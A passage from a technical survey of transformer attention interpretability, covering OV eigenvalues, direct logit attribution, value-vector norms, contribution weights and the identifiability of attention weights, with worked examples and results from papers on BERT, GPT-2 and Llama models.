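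M is enormous, but its eigenvalues take little computation to find. M is the product of a tall matrix, W_E W_V, and a wide one, W_O W_U, and swapping the factors leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged. We can therefore compute them from W_O W_U W_E W_V, which is only a 64 × 64 matrix in a head with 64-entry values.

In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, and many are complex numbers. In the trained one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and the largest entries in their tables also indicated that these heads copy.

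Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying rather than proof. The eigenvalues add up to the same number as the diagonal of M, which holds the effect of each token on its own logit, so a positive sum only establishes that tokens raise their own logits on average. Take a made-up vocabulary of two tokens:

| Token read | Added to the first token | Added to the second token |
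|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 4 |
| Second | −2 | 5 |

The eigenvalues of this table are 1 and 3, both positive, but reading the first token makes that token less likely. Elhage and colleagues also considered looking at the diagonal directly, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, but found no definition of copying fully satisfactory. In somewhat larger models, they saw heads that copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves. An average over the vocabulary can also hide specialized heads. A head that copies names but treats other tokens differently might do well on the test by Wang and colleagues and look unremarkable here.

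The eigenvalues of W_OV itself, without the embedding and unembedding, can help show whether a head erases information. If a head attends only to its own position and has an eigenvalue of −1 for some direction, then, ignoring normalisation, it adds the negative of whatever the residual stream holds along that direction and so erases it. Elhage and colleagues saw heads with large negative eigenvalues that mostly attend to the present token, and suggest that these may clear space in the stream for later layers. On an attention map, such a head shows only a bright diagonal, which is easy to misread as the model keeping a word's information.

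### Direct logit attribution

The methods so far describe what a head would write if it read a given token. Direct logit attribution measures what it did write in one text, and how much that added to the logit of one candidate. It relies on the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. The last normalisation is not linear, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum, but one can hold that number at the value σ_i it had in the run. The logit then splits into separate terms. Apart from biases, the contribution of token j through head h to the logit of token t is

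α_ij^h f̃^h(x_j) u_t / σ_i

where u_t is the column of W_U for token t, and f̃^h(x_j) is the projected value vector after subtracting the mean of its entries and applying the normalisation's learned scale. To explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", one replaces u_t with the difference between the two names' columns. The result has a sign, so a name mover gets a positive number and a negative name mover a negative one, even if their attention weights are equal.

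Wang and colleagues used a simpler version that leaves out the last normalisation. They acknowledged that this scales the numbers incorrectly but found that more elaborate approximations gave similar results.

Direct logit attribution counts only what travels down the residual stream from a head to the output without passing through any other component. In the task with "Mary" and "John", Wang and colleagues found four heads, the S-inhibition heads, that attend from the last position to the second "John". Their output there feeds into the queries of the name movers and turns the name movers' attention away from "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced only this contribution to the queries, the gap between the two names' logits shrank. Direct logit attribution misses this effect, attributing the result to the name movers and almost none of it to the S-inhibition heads. Path patching to the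 output is slightly broader, because it also includes routes through the feed-forward layers.

These routes can carry most of what attention contributes. *Legible-by-Construction* attributes the prediction of "worst" in the Dickens sentence to the parts of a redesigned model, described below. The largest contribution from a feed-forward unit was 2.14, while no head exceeded 0.77. A feed-forward layer processes one position at a time, and the last position holds only the word "the", so any information about "best" that those units used must have arrived through attention. Direct attribution counts that information under the units that used it, so the heads' scores can understate attention's role.

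### Features of the attention output

If much of what heads write doesn't translate into next tokens, it may be better to let the model's own activity supply the vocabulary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this by applying the sparse autoencoder, described earlier for the residual stream, to the outputs of attention layers. A feature is typically active if the dot product of the attention output o_i with a learned vector e_a exceeds a threshold. Since o_i is a sum over heads and tokens, this dot product is also a sum:

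o_i e_aᵀ = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^h f^h(x_j) e_aᵀ

Any output bias adds a constant. One can therefore trace an active feature back to the heads and tokens that produced it, even when several heads each supply only a part and none would reach the threshold alone. Projecting a single W_OV would miss computations spread across heads in this way.

A feature's label describes when the layer writes something, but not what later layers do with it. The autoencoder also reconstructs the output imperfectly. *Legible-by-Construction* adds that the explanation is contained in a separately trained tool, varies with the tool's size and settings, and goes out of date whenever the model changes.

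### The same heads in 2026

In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), Cao, Pruinelli and Thai returned to the heads of the "Mary" and "John" task with a method that connects features to weights. It approximates a weight matrix by a sum of simple components. Each component reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output, and a gate switches it on only for some tokens. The gates come from a sparse set of features of the residual stream, trained together with the components, so each component has a feature that helps to interpret it. The researchers decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 6,144 components each, of which about 32 are active per token.

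For name mover 9.6, they used gradients to estimate which value components at "Mary" mattered most for the answer. The top one responds to words for women. Its strongest effect is to suppress an output component that predicts a male name, and it also promotes one that predicts a female name. So in this sentence the head seems to pass on "female" rather than the specific name "Mary", which is enough to decide between Mary and John.

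The head must write more than gender, though. A component for "female" would promote the same names whether the head had read "Mary" or "Anna", so it couldn't explain the earlier test, in which the right name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for names in general. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they found no component specific to "Mary" and that some of their components are too broad. They analysed a single prompt, and a sentence about two women would have been a harder test.

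For the negative name mover 11.10, the leading value components respond to female pronouns and names, and they act on output components that promote or suppress the next name. This is consistent with a reversed name mover but adds little detail. The queries are more informative, because those of both 9.6 and 11.10 are fed by the same three output components of the S-inhibition head 8.6. This shared input at least partly explains why the two heads look alike on an attention map.

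The evidence is stronger for attention than for values. When Cao and colleagues deleted the query and key components they had identified, attention moved away from "Mary". Their account of what the heads write relies on gradient estimates and on how well directions line up. It also leaves out the normalisation between layers. They did not run the control sentences with three unrelated names that Wang and colleagues had used, and they do not understand many of the components.

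The method extends to larger models. Cao and colleagues decomposed the attention output matrix of one layer in Qwen-3-8B, then gave a language model five texts, four that activated one component and one that activated another. The model picked out the odd text 57% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which the previous section described on a four-layer model, scored 22%. Deleting the components tied to one target feature mostly changed the activity of other features. About 5% of the total change fell on the target, which is 6.7 times the figure for randomly chosen components.

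### Values that are readable by design

*Legible-by-Construction*, from July 2026, changes the model so that its values need less interpretation afterwards. An ordinary value vector has no fixed axes or scale, because W_O can undo any invertible change to it. The new design passes each entry through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

v_j = σ(x_j W_V)

Here σ is the sigmoid. Each entry can now act as a detector, where 1 means some property is present at position j and 0 means it is absent. Because the attention weights add up to 1, the head's weighted sum measures how strongly each property is present among the tokens the head reads. A variant splits the entries into two sets, A and B, and computes "A and B" and "A and not B" for each pair.

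The sigmoid alone doesn't make the detectors clearly on or off, so training adds two penalties. One pushes all entries towards 0, so that a detector stays off unless it is useful. In an ordinary head, training could lower this penalty just by shrinking the values and enlarging W_O, but the sigmoid prevents this. The other is largest at 0.5 and pushes each entry towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

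An earlier version of the design instead constrained each head's output by tying it to the token embeddings, so that it would translate directly into words. This failed because the heads learned an easier way to reduce the training loss. They wrote the same vector everywhere, one that matched overall word frequencies, and their values no longer depended on the text.

In the working designs, between 38% and 62% of value entries varied with the text and were close to 0 or 1 for most tokens. Some respond to words with a plausible common theme. One responds to "body", "mind", "love" and "idea", and another to "everyone", "users" and "politicians". About half of the sampled entries were easy to interpret, while others respond to mixtures such as "regardless", "going" and "the". The constraint makes it possible to read what a head detects, but W_O remains unconstrained, so finding out how the head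 affects the prediction still requires projection or attribution.

According to the abstract, quality matches that of a conventional model, but the results are mixed. These are the scores for 12-layer models with 125 million parameters on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the right word, and lower is better.

| Heads with values between 0 and 1 | Penalty in training | Accuracy | Perplexity |
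|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 25.4% | 109.4 |
| All | Towards 0 | 21.4% | 189.6 |
| All | Towards 0 or 1 | 22.2% | 209.6 |
| All | Both | 23.1% | 146.2 |

With all heads constrained in this way, perplexity is 34% to 92% higher. Perplexity ranges from 110.0 to 149.1 with half the heads constrained, and from 129.6 to 144.4 with the "A and B" variant in every head. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but all three fully constrained models in the table are worse on both measures. Training failed with nine constrained heads and three ordinary ones per layer, because the ordinary heads began to write enormous vectors.

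Longer training does not clearly remove the performance gap. Two models that combine the "A and B" heads with a similarly redesigned feed-forward layer had perplexities of 109.9 and 115.7 after one pass through the training data, close to the conventional model's 109.4. After a second pass, their perplexities fell to 94.6 and 98.2, while the conventional model's fell to 78.1.

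## Value-vector norms: how much each token adds

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on the length of its projected value vector as well as on its attention weight. Kobayashi and colleagues built a measure on this, which they call norm-based analysis. In place of the weight, it uses the length of the whole term that token j contributes to the head's output:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

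The bars denote the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two sides are equal because attention weights are never negative. The weights alone are guaranteed to rank the tokens in the same order only if all the projected value vectors in the head have the same length.

Suppose that a reader at position 3 attends to positions 1, 2 and 3 as follows (the numbers are invented):

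| Position read | Weight | Projected value vector | Weighted vector | Norm of weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.07) | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | (3, 1) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.1 | (−4, 1) | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.41 |

Position 1 gets the most attention but adds the least, with 70% of the weight and only about 6% of the summed norms. Position 2 has 20% of the weight and 57% of the summed norms. The norms add up to 1.11, but the output, (0.2, 0.37), has a length of only 0.42 because norms ignore direction, and the contributions from positions 2 and 3 partly cancel along the first entry.

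### Where to take the norm

Measuring the value vector v_j before the output matrix W_O is applied would be simpler but can mislead, because W_O stretches some directions more than others. If W_O triples the first entry of a value vector and halves the second, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have the same length, reach the residual stream with lengths of 3 and 0.5.

The length of v_j also depends on the arbitrary choice of axes inside the head, but the norm of f(x_j) does not. One can always choose axes for which the output matrix preserves lengths, so that each value vector is exactly as long as f(x_j). The norm of f(x_j) can also be compared between heads, because all heads write to the same residual stream.

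To measure what a token contributes through a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add up its weighted vectors over the heads before taking the norm:

‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖

A token's contributions from different heads have to be summed before taking the norm, because they can cancel. If one head adds (1, 0) from a token and another adds (−1, 0), each contribution has a norm of 1, but their sum is zero. Adding the norms instead would give 2. The sum of the norms is never smaller than the norm of the sum, so adding norms can overstate a token's contribution but never understate it. The calculation omits the output bias because it is the same for every text.

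Brunner and colleagues had proposed a different correction, called effective attention, in 2020. In a long text, a head's value vectors are not all linearly independent, so some changes to the attention weights leave the output unchanged. Effective attention subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In short texts there is nothing to subtract, and Kobayashi and colleagues confirmed that effective attention is then identical to the raw weights. Effective attention also does not account for a value vector's norm when the vector is short but not redundant. Gradients have a similar limitation, since the derivative of α f(x) with respect to f(x) is α, whatever the norm of f(x).

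### Lengths in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and recorded the weights and norms in all 144 heads. The passages came from the earlier study by Clark and colleagues and average 122 tokens in length. Each contains two consecutive paragraphs, with a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph.

The coefficient of variation of ‖f(x)‖ within a head, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged 0.22 across heads, so lengths typically fall between 0.78 and 1.22 times the head's mean. The full range was much wider, from 0.96 to 12.66 in the most variable head and from 1.35 to 6.15 even in the least variable, which had a coefficient of 0.12.

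The input vectors vary less in length than the vectors produced by applying the value and output matrices. BERT normalises the inputs at the end of the previous layer, and their lengths have an average coefficient of variation of 0.12. Most of the additional spread must therefore come from the two matrices. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, these matrices stretched some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

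In BERT, the 22% spread in length varies with the type of token. A random spread of that size would seldom change which token contributes most, because attention weights can differ by a factor of a hundred. Separators, classification tokens, commas and full stops receive very large weights, as Clark and colleagues had reported, but their projected value vectors are generally short, so these tokens contribute little. This fits the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to separators when it has nothing useful to add.

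The rank correlation between weight and norm measures how closely the two offset each other. It is 1 if ranking the vectors by weight gives the same order as ranking them by norm, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

| Token read | Rank correlation of α and ‖f(x)‖ |
|---|---|
| Separator | −0.69 |
| Classification token | −0.34 |
| Comma or full stop | −0.25 |
| Any other token | −0.06 |

These figures pool all heads and all readers. Much of the result for separators seems to come from differences between heads, since the heads that attend to separators most tend to produce short vectors for them. (An appendix describes the calculation as a correlation between weights and *weighted* norms. That is probably a slip, because a weighted norm contains the weight as a factor and would normally rise with it.)

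For ordinary tokens, attention weight is almost uncorrelated with the length of the value vector, so two tokens with the same weight can contribute quite different amounts.

Part of that difference is related to word frequency. Kobayashi and colleagues reconstructed BERT's training data, ranked the words from most to least frequent, and averaged each token's weight and norm over all heads. Frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the norm but only 0.06 with the weight, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors without receiving more attention. They conclude that BERT reduces the contribution of common, less informative words through the norms rather than the weights.

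Special tokens and punctuation account for some of this contrast. The full stop and the comma are the second and third most frequent entries in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and they have high weights and short vectors. Without them and the special tokens, the correlation with the norm is still 0.69, but the correlation with the weight rises to 0.28. Among ordinary words, rarer ones therefore receive somewhat more attention, though frequency is much more closely related to vector length.

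### Word alignment in a translation model

The BERT results show that weights and norms differ, but not which is the better measure. To find out, Kobayashi and colleagues used a task with known answers. They trained a transformer to translate German into English and examined the attention layers where the decoder reads the encoder's vectors for the German sentence as it writes the English one. If these layers link each English word to its German counterpart, researchers should be able to extract a word alignment and compare it with a reference alignment. The alignment error rate measures how much the two disagree, so lower is better.

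The extraction picks one German word for each English word. The weight-based method adds up the weights of all heads in a layer and takes the German word with the largest total. The norm-based method takes the word for which ‖Σ_h α_ij^h f^h(x_j)‖ is largest.

A decoder position has two English words that one could align, the word it has just received and the word it is about to produce. When the decoder has received "a" and is about to write "student", early layers attend mainly to "ein" and late layers to "Schüler". Kobayashi and colleagues therefore scored every layer twice, once against the input word and once against the output word. The scores are averages over five training runs:

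| Method | Error, input word | Error, output word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, best layer | 29.8 | 47.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 25.0 | 41.4 |
| Norms, layer with the largest average norm | 25.0 | 83.0 |

Norms did better than weights in both settings. For the input word, they also beat one dedicated alignment program, fast_align (28.4), but not another, GIZA++ (21.0). The gap between weights and norms was wider with eight heads per layer instead of four, where weights scored 38.7 and norms 26.3.

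The explanation resembles the one for BERT's separators. The decoder often gives a large weight to the token that marks the end of the German sentence, but that token's projected value vector is short. The scoring may have made these large weights hurt the weight-based method's results more. Kobayashi and colleagues kept the end token as a candidate and treated a link to it as no alignment, whereas they believe earlier studies removed it. The norm-based method might lose some of its advantage if the weight-based method skipped that token.

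Finding the best layer requires a reference alignment, which users normally lack. The layer with the largest average norm can be found without one, and for the input word it did as well as the best layer. For the output word, the same rule gave an error of 83.0, twice that of the best layer. Kobayashi and colleagues left the reason to future work, but a layer's average norm doesn't depend on which English word it is compared with, so the rule picks the same layers in both cases. A layer that reliably identifies the counterpart of the input word will usually be wrong about the output word. Its large norms show that it adds a lot to the residual stream, but not that it captures a particular alignment.

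Single heads show the same reversal. Heads with larger average norms tended to have lower errors for the input word (rank correlation −0.44) but higher errors for the output word (0.56). Even for the input word, the head with the largest norm did not reliably have a low error. Its error was between 23.6 and 25.7 in four of the five training runs but 77.5 in the fifth.

### Ordinary tokens in current models

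In both experiments, much of the benefit of using norms comes from a few special tokens with large weights and short value vectors. If all other value vectors in a head were equally long, one could set those tokens aside and read the attention map as before. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly this pattern in LLaMA-2-7B. On web texts of 1,024 tokens, the first token's value vector was much shorter than the rest. The lengths of the others varied little within a head, with a coefficient of variation mostly between 0.02 and 0.03 and rarely above 0.05. The paper's theory therefore treats the lengths of all value vectors after the first as constant within each head.

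These figures are about a tenth of the 0.22 found in BERT, but the two studies measured different things. Mudarisov and colleagues measured the norm of v_j, before the output matrix, and excluded the first token. The BERT figure is the norm of f(x_j), after the output matrix, and includes the special tokens. Value vectors of equal length can have very different lengths after W_O, so the finding doesn't establish that ordinary tokens add equal amounts per unit of attention. Mudarisov and colleagues also don't state whether they averaged the norms over many texts before comparing positions. Averaging would largely remove differences between words, because each position holds a different word in each text.

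The constant also differs from head to head, so even if it carried over to f(x_j), a weight of 0.3 in one head could add much more to the residual stream than the same weight in another.

Some recent work measures norms after the output matrix, often to save memory. A language model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, and many methods shrink the cache by deleting the entries that seem least important. Mai and Kim (2026), in *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference*, compared attention weights with the norms of projected value vectors in Mistral-7B. Some tokens were high on both measures, but others had long vectors and low weights. The norms also varied more widely in deeper layers. This is direct evidence that the two quantities differ in a more recent model, though the comparison shows only a short stretch of tokens.

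Their deletion method scores each cache entry by multiplying the norm of the token's column in the attention map, taken over a window of recent readers, by ‖f(x_j)‖. This follows a result about approximating a matrix product with a few of its terms, where the error is smallest when terms are selected in proportion to the product of their norms. With Llama-3.1-8B and a small cache, the method averaged 45.2 on 16 long-text tasks, compared with 49.5 for the full cache and 43.1 for AdaKV, the best competing method. But it also shares one memory budget across all heads and layers, so the improvement over AdaKV may not come from the norms. CriticalKV, an earlier method that also uses projected value vectors, scored 42.9, slightly below AdaKV, which uses only attention weights.

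Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, offer better evidence about ordinary tokens. In four models of seven to eight billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they set the projected value vectors of selected tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They left out the first token and others whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, so any benefit from norms had to come from the remaining tokens. Multiplying weights by norms identified the important tokens better than weights alone. But they seem to have ranked the vectors of all heads in a layer together, so norms could have helped by distinguishing heads with long vectors from heads with short ones, even if lengths barely varied within each head.

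A regression on Llama-3.1-8B supports the same conclusion. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well different quantities predict a token's share of the layer's output, measured along the output's own direction. For tokens after the first, the attention weight alone explained 45% of the variance. Multiplying it by ‖f(x_j)‖ divided by the length of the output raised this to 58%. Part of the improvement may come from the division, since the output's length varies between query tokens and layers whether or not the value vectors do. The relative norm without the weight explained almost none of the variance. The norms they plotted vary widely, but they pooled these over all layers and heads, so the plots don't contradict Mudarisov and colleagues. The evidence still lacks the coefficient of variation of ‖f(x_j)‖ for ordinary tokens within single heads of a current model.

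Another deletion method, *DropKV* (2026), leaves out the output matrix, W_O. With texts of 128,000 tokens and 5% of the cache, it beat CriticalKV by 3.3 to 7.3 points, depending on the model, on RULER, a long-text benchmark. The paper acknowledges that the two methods also differ in their norms, attention weighting and token selection. The result suggests that a method can score tokens well without W_O, but not that W_O has no effect on what a token adds.

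*DropKV* also uses a different idea of importance. Deleting a token from the cache removes its key as well as its value, so the softmax redistributes its weight over the remaining tokens. If a is the head's weighted average of value vectors, deleting token j changes it by

α_j (a − v_j) / (1 − α_j)

The effect of removing a token depends on how far its value vector lies from the average, not on the vector's length. Removing a long vector that is close to the average can have little effect.

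The same formula holds for projected value vectors. In the example with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, deleting position 1 shifts the output by 0.78, compared with 0.72 for position 2 and 0.47 for position 3. Position 1 adds the least, with a weighted norm of 0.07, but deleting it changes the output the most, because its 70% of the attention weight then goes to two much longer vectors.

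## Value-vector direction: reinforcement and cancellation

A norm measures a vector's length but not its direction. In the example with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, position 3 accounts for 37% of the summed norms even though its vector partly cancels the one from position 2.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to norms on this ground. They found that the final outputs of an attention block point in similar directions at different positions, but the vectors that tokens contribute to those outputs point in much more varied directions, especially in early layers. The same holds in a more recent model, Llama-3.1-8B, in which Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured the cosine between projected value vectors and the attention output. The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and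 −1 for opposite ones. The average was about 0.012, so vectors that oppose the output seem to be nearly as common as vectors that support it.

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure each token by how far its weighted vector reaches along the direction of the output. They call the result the contribution weight:

c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖²

The angle brackets denote the dot product. A positive contribution weight means that the token reinforces the output, and a negative one means that it works against it. Over all tokens, the contribution weights sum to 1, because the weighted vectors sum to o_i:

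Σ_j c_ij = ⟨o_i, Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = ⟨o_i, o_i⟩ / ‖o_i‖² = 1

Writing the dot product as two lengths and a cosine splits the measure into three factors, the attention weight, the relative norm and the alignment with the output:

c_ij = α_ij × ‖f(x_j)‖ / ‖o_i‖ × cos(o_i, f(x_j))

In the running example, the output is (0.2, 0.37), and the factors are as follows:

| Position read | Attention weight | Relative norm | Cosine | Contribution weight |
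|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 7.52 | 0.73 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 9.80 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

Attention weights rank the positions 1, 2, 3. Norms rank them 2, 3, 1, and contribution weights rank them 2, 1, 3. Position 3 comes last by contribution weight because its weight is negative. By absolute value, it comes before position 1, and the order matches that of the norms. Cunningham and Muça Cirone use absolute values when they rank tokens for removal, so their tests do not distinguish tokens that support the output from tokens that oppose it.

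A contribution weight can exceed 1, as position 2 shows, and has no upper limit. If one token adds (1, 0) and another adds (−0.9, 0), the output is (0.1, 0) and the contribution weights are 10 and −9. A large weight may therefore mean that the output is small because the contributions nearly cancel, rather than that the token adds a lot to the residual stream.

Ferrando and colleagues had proposed scoring a token by how close its vector lies to the output. They take the Manhattan distance between the two (the sum of the absolute differences between their entries), subtract it from the output's own Manhattan length, and set negative results to zero. Their version also includes the residual connection and normalisation. Applied only to the attention output in the example, this calculation assigns the whole contribution to position 1. The weighted vector from position 2 overshoots the output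 along the first entry, so its distance from the output equals the output's length and its score is zero.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone object that distances cannot distinguish reinforcement from cancellation and do not divide the output into shares. But Ferrando and colleagues chose the Manhattan distance partly because a few entries of a model's vectors can be far larger than the rest. The Euclidean norm squares the entries, which gives these few even more influence. Contribution weights have a similar weakness, because the dot product multiplies each entry of the token's vector by the corresponding entry of the output.

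### One head or the whole layer

If o_i in the formula is the output of a single head, the contribution weights sum to 1 within each head. If it is the output of the whole layer, they sum to 1 over all tokens and heads together, so they also show how much each head contributes. The same token's contribution through a head can be positive under one definition and negative under the other.

Suppose a second head adds (−0.6, 0) to the output of the example, making the layer's output (−0.4, 0.37). The first head is unchanged, but its contribution weights measured against the layer's output are about 0.09, −0.56 and 0.66. Position 2, which had the largest positive weight, now has a negative one, and position 3 has changed from negative to positive. The within-head weights measure each position's contribution to one head's output, while the across-head weights measure its contribution to what the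 layer adds to the residual stream.

### How much each factor explains

In the regression from the previous section, Cunningham and Muça Cirone predicted the across-head contribution weights in Llama-3.1-8B, and they also tested the cosine as a predictor. They used 32 web texts of up to 512 tokens. For each factor or product of two factors, they sampled five million data points and fitted the contribution weights with a single coefficient. The table gives the share of the variance that each fit explained on data held back from the fitting:

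| Predictor | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative norm | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, multiplying the attention weight by the cosine helps much more than multiplying it by the norm. One reason is that the cosine can be negative. Attention weights and norms are never negative, so their product can't predict which tokens oppose the output. Results on a set of mathematical word problems were similar, with 0.455 for attention alone, 0.587 with the norm and 0.863 with the cosine.

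Unlike for other tokens, the first token's attention weight is almost useless for predicting its contribution, which depends mostly on its value vector. That vector also tends to point against those of other tokens, a property connected with attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone pooled all tokens, the ranking of norm and cosine reversed, with attention and the norm explaining 0.489 of the variance and attention and the cosine only 0.305. The cosine therefore adds more information than the norm only when the first token is excluded.

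The product of all three factors would explain all of the variance, because it is the contribution weight by definition. The regression therefore ranks the factors but does not validate the measure. Showing that contribution weights identify the tokens a model depends on requires interventions, such as removing tokens.

Alignment also concentrates the contributions on fewer tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured how widely each head spreads its attention over tokens after the first, using entropy, which is higher for a wider spread. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average was 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for weighted norms and 2.27 for absolute contribution weights. The drop from 2.61 to 2.27 is roughly the difference between an even spread over 14 tokens and one over 10.

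### Different weights with the same output

If value vectors can cancel, a head can also change its attention weights without changing its output. Suppose three projected value vectors are one-dimensional, with entries 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Every later layer receives the same vector, even though the attention maps differ.

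Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternatives exist whenever a text is long enough. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. Write a reader's weights as a row vector a, and stack the projected value vectors as the rows of a matrix F, so that the output is aF. Adding a vector b to the weights leaves the output unchanged if

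bF = 0

The entries of b must also sum to 0, so that the new weights still sum to 1. With value vectors of d_v entries, these conditions amount to at most d_v + 1 independent equations. A text of n tokens has n weights, so at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions of change remain when n is larger than d_v + 1. The softmax makes every weight positive, and a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. BERT's heads have 64-entry value vectors, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

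Very different attention weights might have led to the same answer, which weakens the argument that the model gave that answer because it attended to a certain word. The model's actual weights are still certain, since anyone running the model can record them. Contribution weights can also differ while the output stays the same. In the example with values 0, 1 and 2, they are 0, 0.2 and 0.8 for the first set of attention weights and 0, 0.6 and 0.4 for the second.

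### Effective attention

Effective attention, the correction from the previous section, removes this freedom. It splits a into two perpendicular parts, one that F maps to zero and one that produces the whole output, and keeps only the second. Both sets of weights in the one-entry example have the same effective attention, (0, 0.2, 0.4). These numbers no longer add to 1, and in other cases some are negative.

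For the running example with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, effective attention is about (0.02, 0.24, 0.13). Position 1 loses nearly all of its weight because slightly larger weights on the other two positions can replace its short vector. But position 3 still has a positive weight even though its contribution opposes the output, so effective attention cannot replace a measure of direction.

In BERT, effective attention became less correlated with raw attention as texts grew beyond 64 tokens. It also lacked raw attention's peak in attention to separators in the middle layers. In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) compared the two in BERT models fine-tuned on five language tasks. They sorted attention maps by shape, using a classifier trained on raw attention maps. On a paraphrase task, mainly vertical stripes, which usually indicate attention to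 special tokens, appeared in 31.8% of raw attention maps but 13.0% of effective attention maps. The share with block patterns rose from 3.4% to 25.5%.

Separators and punctuation generally lost weight, but the classification token did not. Kobayashi and colleagues had found that all three contributed little. The two studies used different texts and differently trained versions of BERT, so their measures may not explain the disagreement.

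Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, pointed out that Brunner and colleagues had checked only whether the alternative weights were valid probabilities, not whether queries and keys could produce them. Scores computed from 64-entry queries and keys form a matrix of rank at most 64, which rules out many attention maps for longer texts. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed 1,000 alternative maps for each of a set of film reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, and every map required a score matrix of higher rank than the head could produce.

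However, the experiment drew the alternatives at random, and random matrices almost always have full rank, so it shows that most alternatives are unreachable but not that all are. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues had claimed, but still not guaranteed to be unique. If the keys are held fixed as well as the values, the reader can change its weights only through the 64 entries of its query, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 conditions. This would normally leave no continuous range of alternatives, though separate ones could still exist.

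They also gave each head 512-entry value vectors, which made the weights unique in texts of up to about 380 tokens. In small classifiers with one attention layer, this design was about as accurate as the usual one, and sometimes more accurate.

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, instead changed the definition of effective attention. Their version, efficient attention, removes only the component of the attention weights that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the remaining weights still sum to 1. They also claim to prove that these weights are never negative, which would make efficient attention a probability distribution. This is incorrect, since with values of 0, 1 and 2 and attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, efficient attention is about (0.76, 0.33, −0.09).

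All of these results concern the output for a single text. Behaviour over all possible inputs can reveal much more. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves this for stacks of single-head attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers. Apart from exceptional cases, the complete input-output function of such a stack determines the matrix behind each layer's scores, and therefore the attention weights for every input. Each of these matrices combines the layer's own weights with the value matrices of the layers before it, and these factors cannot be determined separately. The last layer's scores also become harder to detect as the stack gets deeper. Detecting them from derivatives at an input of zero requires third-order derivatives in a one-layer stack and 55th-order derivatives in a four-layer stack.

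### Directions that later layers read

Contribution weights compare each token with the layer's whole output, but a later head responds to only some directions of the residual stream. Suppose one token adds (3, 0) and another adds (0, 0.1). The output is then (3, 0.1), and the contribution weights are about 0.999 and 0.001. If a later head uses only the second entry, everything it receives from this layer comes from the second token.

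The sign of a contribution weight can also mislead. In the running example, position 3 has a weight of −0.24, yet it supplies 0.1 of the 0.37 in the output's second entry. A head that reads only this entry gets 27% of its value from a token whose negative weight classes it as opposing the output.

If we know which component reads the output, we can project each token's contribution onto the direction that component reads. Direct logit attribution does this for the final prediction, using the direction of a token's logit instead of o_i. Several later components may read the same output in different directions, and each direction would give its own ranking of the tokens. The geometry alone does not show how often these rankings differ much in trained models.

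A large component may also have no effect on the output of later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) examines this possibility for steering vectors, which researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. If a linear approximation of the later layers maps a vector to zero, adding that vector does not change the approximated output, whatever its length. A token's contribution weight could likewise be large because of a component that does not affect the prediction.

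## Attention sinks: high weight on tokens that supply little

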